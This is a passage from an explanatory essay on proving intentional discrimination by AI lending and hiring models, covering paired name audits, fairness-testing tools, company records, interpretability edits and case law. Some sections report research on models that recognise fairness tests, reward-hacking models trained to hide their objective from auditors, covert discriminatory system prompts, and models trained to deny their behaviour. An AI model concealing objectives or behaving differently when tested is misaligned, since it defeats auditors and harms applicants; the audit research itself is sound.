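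The tester needs some controls before trusting the 4.5. Submitting identical copies shows how often the model changes its answer at random. If 80 in 1,000 identical pairs disagree, much of the 180 is noise. Random changes should fall evenly in both directions, though, so they could hardly produce 120 against 60. She should also swap one group A name for another. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models which rank CVs could react as strongly to edits unrelated to demographics as to changes of race or gender.

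A tester also needs many names, because a thousand pairs that all used the same two names would mostly measure the model's response to those two names. For this reason, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how language models invest in start-ups, bases its statistics on the 36 founder names rather than the number of answers.

It also warns that a company renting a model from a provider may not know when the provider changes it. An auditor cannot tell from the answers alone whether the provider has changed how it runs the model or replaced it with another under the same name. A test in November may therefore not describe the model that refused somebody in March, so the tester should keep every answer with its date.

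A real lender may reject invented applicants because it checks identities and credit files. False statements on a loan application can also be a crime, particularly if the lender is a bank. The law is more lenient toward tests of websites. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that researchers who wanted to test hiring sites with fake profiles would not commit a federal computer crime merely by breaching the sites' terms. Once a lawsuit is under way, it is easier to have an expert run the pairs on a copy of the lender's system.

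### What audits of hiring models have found

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. They drew the work history, education and skills at random and attached names that signalled race and sex. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar records, and many gave Black men lower scores than white men.

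*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) gives figures for one of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a scale of 0 to 100, Black women scored 0.38 points above white men and Black men 0.30 points below. If an employer advanced everyone scoring at least 80, about 35% of applicants, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to advance than white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. An audit by race alone would have nearly missed these differences, because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's lower ones.

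Newer models often favour applicants with Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of CVs for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Every later model had either no reliable gap or a gap of up to 3 percentage points in favour of Black names. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and had disappeared by GPT-5.4-mini in March 2026.

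Two teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and disagreed about which sex it favoured. An and colleagues asked it for a score and found that it favoured women, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no and found that it favoured men by 1.9 points. Similarly, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive race and gender bias while the other found neither.

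Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the source of the newer pattern. They tested 29 models across 177 occupations, stating candidates' traits outright instead of hinting at them through names. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. For ten models, the researchers compared versions from before and after alignment, the last stage of training, in which developers fit a model to human norms. Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had suspected the same cause when they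 found models slightly favouring women and non-white candidates.

Test prompts with little context may understate such gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates to their test prompts. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates, and the simple anti-bias instructions that had worked in plainer tests stopped working.

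In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous CVs into 12 versions each, for two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five estimated more for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. But to imitate the way people describe each sex, the researchers had also called men "technical" and women "understanding", and given them different leadership phrases. When they tested these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, the latter accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap at most, and in some cases for no detectable part of it. Extra cues make a test more realistic, but they also let the defendant argue that the model was responding to job-related differences, since an employer may legitimately pay more for a technical lead than for a people manager.

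The most careful recent audit found almost no evidence of discrimination. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer credit and emergency patients to five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic signal. One side experiment seemed to show a racial difference of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups had been given different applications. The difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared matching applications.

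None of these audits can replace a test of the lender's system. The direction of a gap changes with the model, the year, the wording and the kind of answer requested, so a claimant has to run her pairs with the lender's own prompt and model. If the result favours group B, a group A applicant can use it. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group need not meet a higher standard of proof.

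### Who gets to see an advertisement

Audits of advertising predate most of this work, and they must account for an extra party because the advertiser specifies who may see an advertisement and the platform's software then selects who among them does.

In an early experiment, described in the Stanford AI Lab's guide to discrimination law for machine learning researchers, Datta and colleagues had 1,000 fresh browsers visit the same employment websites. They told Google that half the browsers' users were men and half were women. Google then showed a career-change advertisement 1,816 times to the male group and 311 times to the female group. Datta and colleagues found unequal treatment but could not tell whether the advertiser, Google or other advertisers' bids had caused it.

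In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave each the same target audience, so the advertiser's targeting could not explain differences in who saw them. Facebook showed the lumber industry jobs to an audience that was 90% male and the supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. Facebook could defend this result by saying that it had merely found the people most likely to be suitable. To test that defence, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired jobs that had the same requirements but were at companies with different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, which has a larger share of women drivers. Facebook still showed the paired advertisements to men and women in different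 proportions, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

After several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to remove age and gender targeting from advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, and Google announced similar limits in 2020. These changes restricted what advertisers could ask for but did not affect the delivery software that Ali and Imana had tested. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's owner, went further. Chien and colleagues report that Meta had to stop using traits such as race and gender in its targeting systems for housing advertisements, develop alternatives and pay $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. They also list a complaint in which the group Real Women in Trucking accuses Meta of delivering job advertisements by sex and age. In 2024 Imana and colleagues used their pairing method again and found that Meta showed for-profit college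 advertisements to relatively more Black users than it did advertisements for comparable public universities.

### Software that writes the pairs

Metamorphic testing is one method software engineers use to test programs whose correct output is unknown. It checks whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as they should be. For example, nobody knows the right decision on a loan in advance, but changing the applicant's name should not change the decision. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes fixed sets of name substitutions for these tests, so that developers could report violations in the same way for every model.

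*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that does something similar for any program with a defined list of inputs. Themis generates inputs at random, changes only the protected trait, and reports the share for which the output changes in either direction. The paper calls this causal discrimination. For the lender's language model, with names standing in for the trait, the score would be 180 in 1,000, or 18%. For the credit model it would be zero, because that model has no input for group membership to change.

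FlipTest (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) is designed for that second situation. It compares each person with a realistic counterpart in the other group, rather than changing one entry on a form. It finds these counterparts using optimal transport, which matches the members of two groups so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. It then lists the people whose counterparts get a different decision, and the inputs on which these people and their counterparts differ most.

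Suppose FlipTest matches the lender's 2,000 group B applicants with 2,000 group A counterparts. The credit model refuses 340 people whose counterparts it approves, and approves 40 whose counterparts it refuses. The net difference of 300 reflects the gap in approval rates, 60% for group A and 45% for group B, because the counterparts as a whole resemble group A. Much of that gap comes from credit records, so FlipTest counts people refused for lawful reasons along with those refused for suspicious ones. It is more useful for showing where to look. If recent moves separate most of the 340 from their counterparts, an investigator should ask how the model uses time at the current address.

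| Method | What the tester changes | What counts as discrimination | Result at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name pairs | The name | More answers going against one group than the other | 120 against 60 for the language model |
| Themis | The trait itself, or a stand-in | Any answer that changes | 18% for the language model, 0% for the credit model |
| FlipTest | The whole application, to match a realistic counterpart | A different decision for the counterpart | 380 of 2,000 for the credit model |

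FlipTest can also reveal unfairness that doesn't show up in approval rates. If a model refused many older people in group B but approved enough younger ones to compensate, the two groups' approval rates could be equal while the list of changed decisions was long.

### From a positive result to a purpose

The split of 120 to 60 proves that the language model's recommendation depends on the applicant's name. Income and credit history cannot explain the split, because the tester held them fixed. The Texas provision on disparate impact doesn't prevent the use of this result, because the test compares two versions of one application rather than the outcomes of two groups. But the test doesn't show how the dependence arose or whether anyone intended it.

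Intent is easier to infer with a human employer, because the person who reads the name also makes the decision. In *Teamsters* the Supreme Court accepted that a court can sometimes infer a discriminatory motive from the mere fact of different treatment. At the lender, the manager may never have seen a name. The model's dependence on names could come from the provider's training text, from the final stage of training, which Wang and colleagues studied, or from the lender's own examples and instructions. A British claimant would have less left to prove, because direct discrimination does not require intent.

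A tester can sometimes find the source of the gap from outside. If the lender built its system on a public model, she can run the same 1,000 pairs on that model with a plain instruction. If the public model splits 62 to 60, something the lender added must have created the gap, and the 400 invented applications with group B names would be an obvious possible cause. If it splits 118 to 61, the lender probably inherited the problem, and carelessness is a more likely explanation than intent.

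The lender's response to the result may be better evidence of intent. A manager who keeps time at the current address as an input can claim that she accepted the harm for the sake of accuracy. She can hardly claim that about names, which a lender has no lawful reason to use in judging risk and can easily delete from the text. If she reads the figures and leaves the names in, a court could reasonably infer that she was content with the effect, and perhaps that she wanted it. She might just be slow, so the inference gets stronger with each month and each reminder.

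### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

Law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that paired tests rest on a mistaken idea of race. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how white people treat one another. Paired tests, she argues, treat race like that make-up, as something that can be added to or removed from a person who otherwise stays the same. In her view, race is a position in society that consists partly of the neighbourhoods, schools and treatment that come with it, so a test that holds all of these fixed leaves out most of race.

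The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to software in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Computer scientists often draw diagrams that show sex as a cause of things such as a person's choice of university department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many of these things are part of what being a man or a woman means in a society, so sex is not a separate cause of them. The Stanford AI Lab mentions a narrower worry among statisticians, that because race and sex are fixed at conception, a test that controls for anything later, such as education, may remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

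The usual reply is that the tester varies what the decision-maker perceives, not what the applicant is. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), Greiner and Rubin measure the trait's effect from the moment the decision-maker first perceives it. The applicant's schooling and income are settled by then, so the tester may hold them fixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise limited their claims to distinctively Black names, not Black applicants in general.

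This reply seems sufficient for an intent claim. Disparate treatment depends on how the decision-maker perceived the applicant, and under *Abercrombie* even an employer's unconfirmed suspicion could be enough. Models are an even simpler case because the name is text that the tester can replace.

Another problem is that names can also convey social class or recent immigration. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little connection between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name. Kline and colleagues could not detect differences in callbacks between names of the same race and sex. Both studies tested human recruiters, so someone testing the lender's language model should choose group A and group B names from several social backgrounds and check whether background affects the model's output.

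The objection is much stronger when a defendant relies on a test that found no discrimination. If belonging to group B partly means having moved often and attended particular schools, a test that holds addresses and schools fixed leaves out most of the ways a model could work against the group.

### Why a clean result does not clear a model

If the tester ran her 1,000 name pairs on the lender's credit model, both names in every pair would get the same result. Yet 100 people in group B would still lose their loans because of the manager's request for time at the current address. Any developer who wanted to exclude a group and knew how auditors work would leave out the names and rely on something else.

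A tester can also vary an input that correlates with group membership, such as how recently the applicant moved. Suppose she submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant moved last year or five years ago. In 140 pairs the model approves only the applicant who moved five years ago, and in no pair does it approve only the recent mover. She has shown from outside that the model penalises recent moves. Because group B moves more often, she can also show that the penalty affects that group most. But she had to guess which input to test. The model might respond to a combination of inputs that nobody would think to test, and tests with access to its internals have a better chance of finding it.

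Language models can infer a person's group from text that testers have not identified as a signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews evidence that models have made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of CVs stripped of identifying details. A lender's system that reads applicants' own writing could pass every test that varies their names and still score them lower for writing the way group B does.

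Sometimes a test doesn't measure where the harm occurs. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million summaries of CVs that four models wrote under different names. The evaluative language changed, mostly in extreme cases, while the facts hardly did. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions were unstable in both directions. An audit that compares averages would probably not detect these differences.

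Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests that the models had been given earlier and asked what the requests were for. When a request had contained one application under four names, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without being prompted towards that answer. They had also ranked every such set as a tie. These ties prove little, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, and the ties do not show how the models would treat different applicants in ordinary use.

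Small audits miss small gaps, too. Suppose that, in the long run, a model favours only the group A version in 2% of pairs and only the group B version in 1%. In 1,000 pairs, the tester would expect 20 results favouring A and 10 favouring B, a difference of only 1.8 standard errors. She would need about 2,400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Meanwhile, a lender with 10,000 applicants a year might be turning away 20 people in group B because of their names.

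Kline and colleagues thought that companies could use evidence of equal treatment to defend against a charge of discrimination, although they expected a court to want more. The lender would certainly offer its 1,000 matching pairs. These are evidence that the credit model doesn't read names, but nobody has accused it of that, and they don't show why a manager asked to include time at the current address.

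## What can company records and the model's internals show?

Any note explaining why the manager wanted time at the current address is in the lender's files. People who build a model leave many records, such as design documents, messages, test results and logs of training runs. An expert who obtains the finished model can also examine its internals. Records are better evidence of purpose, but the internals can show how a choice affected the model, which may help an investigator decide whose messages to read.

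### What each record could prove

A record that gives the reason for a choice can prove purpose, but under *Feeney*, a record showing only that somebody knew about the gap cannot. The table lists the evidence roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Record | Example at the lender | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Message, system prompt or labelling guide that names the group | "Keep group B under 1,000 a year" | Purpose, almost by itself |
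| Training code and experiment logs | A script that ranks candidate models by fewest approvals in group B | Purpose, if the person who ran it understood the ranking |
| Notes on rejected variables | Staff dropped a useful input because it cost group A 300 loans, but kept the address input | A different standard for each group |
| Instruction that uses a stand-in | A prompt that prefers "settled" applicants | Purpose, if other records show what its writer meant |
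| Design document | "Predict default within two years" | Whether a later explanation is genuine |
| Complaints and the replies | Three complaints about names, and no change | Knowledge, and perhaps approval of the effect |
| Bias test result | The Monday report on approvals by group | Knowledge of the gap |

The order can change with the facts. The Monday report is weak evidence alone and much stronger beside the Wednesday request.

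The wording of a system prompt, the standing instruction a language model receives before it reads each application, may reveal little about whether the prompt was designed to discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had a language model decide invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. A second model repeatedly rewrote the system prompt to find versions that lowered approvals for Black names only. None of the best prompts from its four runs mentioned race. One told the model to approve borrowers whose name and location fitted the area's traditional homeowners. With that prompt, the model approved 24.4% of the white-named applicants and 2.8% of the Black-named ones. With a vaguer prompt, which asked for extra scrutiny of anyone who seemed atypical, the approval rates were 19.6% and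 17.8%.

A judge who read only the vaguer prompt might see ordinary caution. The search that produced it was anything but ordinary, because it scored every candidate prompt by

*a* − 0.15*b*,

where *a* is the gap between the two groups' average approval probabilities and *b* is how far the white-named applicants' average had moved from its original level. If the lender's logs contained a score like that, nobody would need to interpret the word "settled". Logs are also harder to tidy up than memos, since software usually writes them automatically and dates each entry. When an analyst has a coding assistant run the search, the typed request may survive too, where a colleague might have heard it only in conversation.

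Labelling guides are easy to overlook because they shape the training data without appearing in it. Suppose the lender pays contractors to mark old applications as reliable or unreliable, and trains its language model on their answers. If the guide tells them to mark anyone living at a relative's address as unreliable, and this is more common in group B, the training file will show only the resulting ones and zeros. An investigator needs the guide, its earlier drafts and the messages about why somebody added that instruction.

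Design documents can help either side. In *Texas Enters the AI Sandbox with TRAIGA*, an article for trial lawyers about the Texas statute, Vital and Clark call internal documentation "absolutely pivotal" and advise companies to preserve audit trails that show their systems' legitimate aims. The advice is sensible, but a company that expects to show its records to a court will write them with the court in mind. A routine message from an analyst who didn't expect a court to read it is usually better evidence of why the team did something.

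### What the Texas attorney general can demand

After a single complaint, the attorney general can demand records from a company before filing any lawsuit. The Texas Legislature listed what such a civil investigative demand may cover:

- the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
- the type of data used to train it
- the categories of data it takes as inputs
- its outputs
- the measures by which the company judges its performance
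- its known limitations
- monitoring and safeguards after launch
- any other documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation.

For several of these items, a "high-level description" is enough, and the company can write it after the complaint arrives. Such a description is unlikely to reveal why a manager wanted an input. Messages and logs fall under the last item, so the lender would probably dispute whether they are "reasonably necessary". The item on performance measures could still expose an incomplete answer. If the lender lists accuracy and profit, but an analyst's table turns out to have a column for group B's approvals, the lender will have to explain the omission.

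To use the 60-day cure period, the lender would have to document its fix and change its policies where necessary. It could remove the address input, retrain the model and send the new test results. A judge might then never consider the manager's reasons. If the lender broke its written promise, it would face only the smaller penalty for curable violations. The attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, even if the purpose is clear from its design documents.

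The defences fit awkwardly with a rule based on intent. Besides testing, a defendant can escape liability by discovering the violation through feedback, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company cannot easily discover its own purpose, but it can discover an employee's, for example if auditors find the manager's message. The wording of the defence does not require the company to act on that discovery. A court might be reluctant to protect a lender that found the message and kept the model, but it would need some other basis for requiring the lender to act.

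### Pleading intent before seeing the documents

Private claimants, by contrast, must state a plausible claim before discovery begins. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint at the start. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, likens this motion to a legal "So what?" because the defendant argues that even if everything in the complaint is true, there is no claim.

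*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the leading case on what a complaint must allege, concerned discriminatory purpose. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim detained after the attacks of September 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had approved harsh conditions for detainees because of their race, religion or national origin. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the facts he described had a more likely lawful explanation, and that simply asserting a bad purpose added nothing. Claimants do not have to prove their case in the complaint. In *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002), the Court held that an employee's complaint need not set out every element of the *McDonnell Douglas* method. Under *Comcast*, however, a claimant suing over race discrimination in contracts must plead from the start that race was a but-for cause.

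In her complaint, a refused applicant in group B could cite a letter from the lender that lists "length of time at current address" among its reasons, public statistics showing that group B moves more often, and paired tests showing that the model penalises recent moves. All of this is equally consistent with a lender that uses the input because it predicts default. She would need evidence of why the lender used it, perhaps a former analyst's account of the Wednesday request, or the managers' old instruction to ask group B for extra documents.

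Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff against Workday, could observe even less. Kim and Eisler write that he submitted more than 100 applications through its platform and was rejected every time, often outside business hours and once within an hour. That pattern suggests that a machine was deciding but gives little indication of why it rejected him. Public data help in some industries. Chien and colleagues note that plaintiffs suing Navy Federal Credit Union over race discrimination in mortgages cited a regulator's research on figures that mortgage lenders must report. The invented lender makes unsecured loans, so it doesn't report those figures.

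### Secrets, privileged tests and missing records

Chien and colleagues studied 15 enforcement actions and found that agencies can compel disclosure, but that companies often hand over partial or inconsistent information because of poor documentation or strategic withholding. An expert's conclusion can depend on which records survive. If the lender kept its version history only from the launch of the current model, an expert would see 900 approvals in group B but not that the previous version would have approved 1,000. Chien and colleagues want better methods for reconstructing old models from fragments of code and deployment logs.

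Once a private suit is under way, each side can demand relevant material that is not privileged and is proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets have less protection than companies sometimes suggest. Federal courts do not treat them as absolutely privileged, and a judge can order a company to show its code to the other side's experts under a confidentiality order. Kim and Eisler consider trade secret objections a smaller problem than the fact that most algorithmic discrimination goes undetected.

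Legal privilege has been a bigger obstacle. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiff asked for the group membership data Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that none existed, and the judge accepted that. The plaintiff also asked for internal test and audit data, arguing that privilege covers conversations with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Workday answered that its lawyers had selected the data.

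On 29 May 2026 the judge let Workday withhold its bias tests as privileged, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Lawyers had curated the data for legal advice, not business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that under the contract, customers own what they put into the system. But the judge did order Workday to hand over its reports to the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools as its customers, so the reports bear on what it knew about possible disparities.

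Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing. For an intent claim, the ruling mainly makes it harder to prove that somebody knew, which is the bottom row of the table. It might not protect the lender's manager if she used a lawyer's table of approvals by group to pick a model, because part of the judge's reasoning would not apply to that business use. A claimant's lawyer can also ask her under oath what she knew about the approval rates, because privilege protects communications, not facts.

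Regulation B separately protects lenders' voluntary self-tests, but only those that create information the loan files do not contain. If the lender ran 1,000 name pairs through its language model, the results could qualify, but a breakdown of actual approvals by group could not. The lender must also take corrective action when a test shows that a violation probably occurred. So the lender is likely to lose the protection when a claimant most wants the result, such as when the manager reads that the model favours group A names by 120 to 60 and leaves the names in.

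Companies may lawfully discard some records before anyone sues. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months, while applicants have five years to sue. The rule doesn't require lenders to keep rejected models. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails to do so and the records are lost for good, the federal rules allow a judge to order measures to repair the harm to the other side. A jury may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), with a narrow exception for careless losses that leave the other side without a workable case.

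Missing training logs prove very little if the lender's system erases them every 90 days, but they could prove a great deal if an analyst erased them by hand the day after the attorney general's demand arrived. The claimant still has to show why the analyst did it.

### Representing race and using it

A language model converts each application into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in dozens of successive layers before it answers. Researchers with a copy of the model can read and change these numbers. They can test whether the activations contain information about the applicant's race, in which case the model represents race, and whether the answer depends on that information, in which case the model uses it.

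Evidence that a model represents race internally means little by itself, because a model trained on ordinary text will notice what a name suggests, as a human reader does. Tripathy and Buckmann's main experiment shows that this representation can have little effect on decisions. They ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through Google's Gemma 3, which approved 27.27% of the white-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. The answers differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black one. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a large value in the second-last, before nearly vanishing in the final one.

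To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by as much as 40 and added it to the activations of 32 approved applications with white names. Adding it in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Adding the difference between two sets of names from the same race had much less effect. Subtracting the original difference from the activations of refused applications with Black names rarely produced an approval. In another model, Qwen2.5, refusals were easier to turn into approvals than approvals into refusals.

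Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that somebody could exploit. That matters for security, but it is weak evidence against a lender, because adding a much-magnified signal shows only that the model could use race. The 12 pairs against 10 suggest that it did not use race without the added signal. To show actual use, an expert has to remove the model's own race signal and see whether the decisions change.

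Karvonen and Marks did this for hiring. They collected activations for text about two groups, such as Black and white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. For each application they then replaced

*v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*,

where *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length one, *v*·*u* is the application's position along it, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, the midpoint is 1, and every application moves to 1. Whatever else the activations contain stays as it was.

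They made this change in every layer of four models whose internals are public. In realistic hiring prompts, it cut gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The change also reduced the gaps when CVs revealed race only through membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The direction came from separate texts that did not involve those colleges, so this suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college, and not just prestige.

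Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its hiring decision when the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so it did not help reveal the bias.

For the invented lender, an expert could neutralise the direction for names in its language model and rerun the 1,000 pairs. If the split falls from 120 against 60 to 63 against 61, the model was using what the names conveyed about the group. The same test is harder to interpret for the credit model, even if it is a neural network whose activations can be edited. Strong credit records are more common in group A, so a direction that separates the groups also separates strong records from weak ones. If neutralising it raised group B's approvals from 900 to 1,060, nobody could tell how many of the extra 160 came from removing information about debts. The expert should find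 the direction by comparing applicants with similar records.

Removal can also be incomplete. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that averaging out a model's representation of race cut its bias by 37% to 57%, but the representation carried over poorly to prompts in another format. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that intervening on neurons tied to explicit racial terms corrected models' guesses about patients' race better than intervening on indirectly related neurons, which left some bias behind. If an expert's edit changes nothing, the expert may therefore simply have edited the wrong part.

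Experts can also often dispute what an internal feature means. In an example from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a translation model gives a doctor a male pronoun, and researchers could interpret the same neuron as representing either a doctor or a man. Each side's expert would choose the interpretation that helps their client. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that developers can also produce misleading explanations, and that even honest ones are partial.

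### Searching for an objective that somebody trained in

Some researchers have looked inside models for a purpose that a developer deliberately put there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three found the objective, using the model's internals, its training data and cleverly designed prompts. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model prompts, which is roughly the access an outside tester has compared with an expert who has the lender's files.

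For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach the behaviour and two to teach the model not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession.

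The behaviour most like discrimination came from a model that only praised researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find it. A method that made the model write its users' messages helped in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models, because the invented users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic. An expert could try this on the lender's language model and check whether the applicants it invents have group B names unusually often. However, the agent had ten guesses, which is generous by a court's standards, and it ran on a fairly small model, so these rates are a poor guide to what a stronger investigator could find.

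Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning looks more promising. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed unrelated web text to 33 specially trained models and to the originals, and compared their activations on the first few words. An AI agent given these differences identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the details over 30 times better. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces. The lender's 400 invented applications are only part of a few thousand examples, so their trace might be faint, and a developer could dilute it further to hide it.

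*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) tested a simpler version of the same idea. One model was trained on a collection of comments that included toxic ones, and another on the same collection without them. A language model standing in for a human judge could tell which was which from lists of internal features, and it did better when given more features.

### Design or accident

These methods can show what a model learned, and sometimes that it learned this during the lender's own training rather than from the public model the lender started with. Because they cannot show why someone trained it that way, the expert's finding is mainly a reason to examine the file of training examples and question the person who wrote it.

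Evidence that the developer trained the model to hide its behaviour could strengthen the inference that it was designed to discriminate. Many of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built readily disclosed their behaviour until the researchers trained them not to. Suppose the lender's fine-tuning examples included dozens of replies to auditors denying that the model uses names, while the rest trained it to mark down applicants with names common in group B. Few honest developers would have a reason to write both sets. The denials alone would prove nothing, because ordinary safety training also teaches models to deny discriminating.

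The credit model has still less to reveal, because its use of time at the current address is already in plain sight.

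## How have intent claims against algorithms fared?

Few claims of intentional discrimination by software have got far enough for an expert to examine the model. The claims that led to payments or changes in practice mostly involved systems in which someone had openly used a protected trait, either as a cut-off or as an option clients could select. Private claims over models that learned their own rules have tended to stall before the company had to hand over documents. No court appears to have held a trial on whether a company designed a learned model to discriminate.

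### An age limit written into software

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, which sued in 2022, the company had set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified people that way in 2020. One applicant entered her real date of birth and the software rejected her at once. When she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, the company offered her an interview.

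The age limits were themselves the evidence of intent, as the openly sex-based policy was in *Johnson Controls*. iTutorGroup's main defence would have been that youth was a genuine requirement of the job. Age law permits that defence, but it is hard to argue for online tutoring. The company settled in August 2023 without admitting wrongdoing and paid $365,000, or less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. Lawyers often describe this as the EEOC's first settlement over AI in hiring, but nothing in the allegations indicates that the software used machine learning, and a programmer could have written the rule in one line of code.

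One changed date was persuasive evidence against iTutorGroup because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. A single test would be weaker evidence against the invented lender's language model, whose answers vary. In the tester's 1,000 pairs, the model approved the group A version and refused the group B version 120 times, so a group B applicant who tried both names once would have a 12% chance of that result. The chance would be 9% with an equally erratic model that had no preference, so the result would multiply the odds that the model favours group A by only about 1.3. If iTutorGroup's software had been equally erratic and had no age limit, the applicant would also have had a 9% chance of seeing what she saw. With the age limit, that result was almost certain, so her experiment multiplied the odds that the software had one by about 11.

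### The options Facebook gave advertisers

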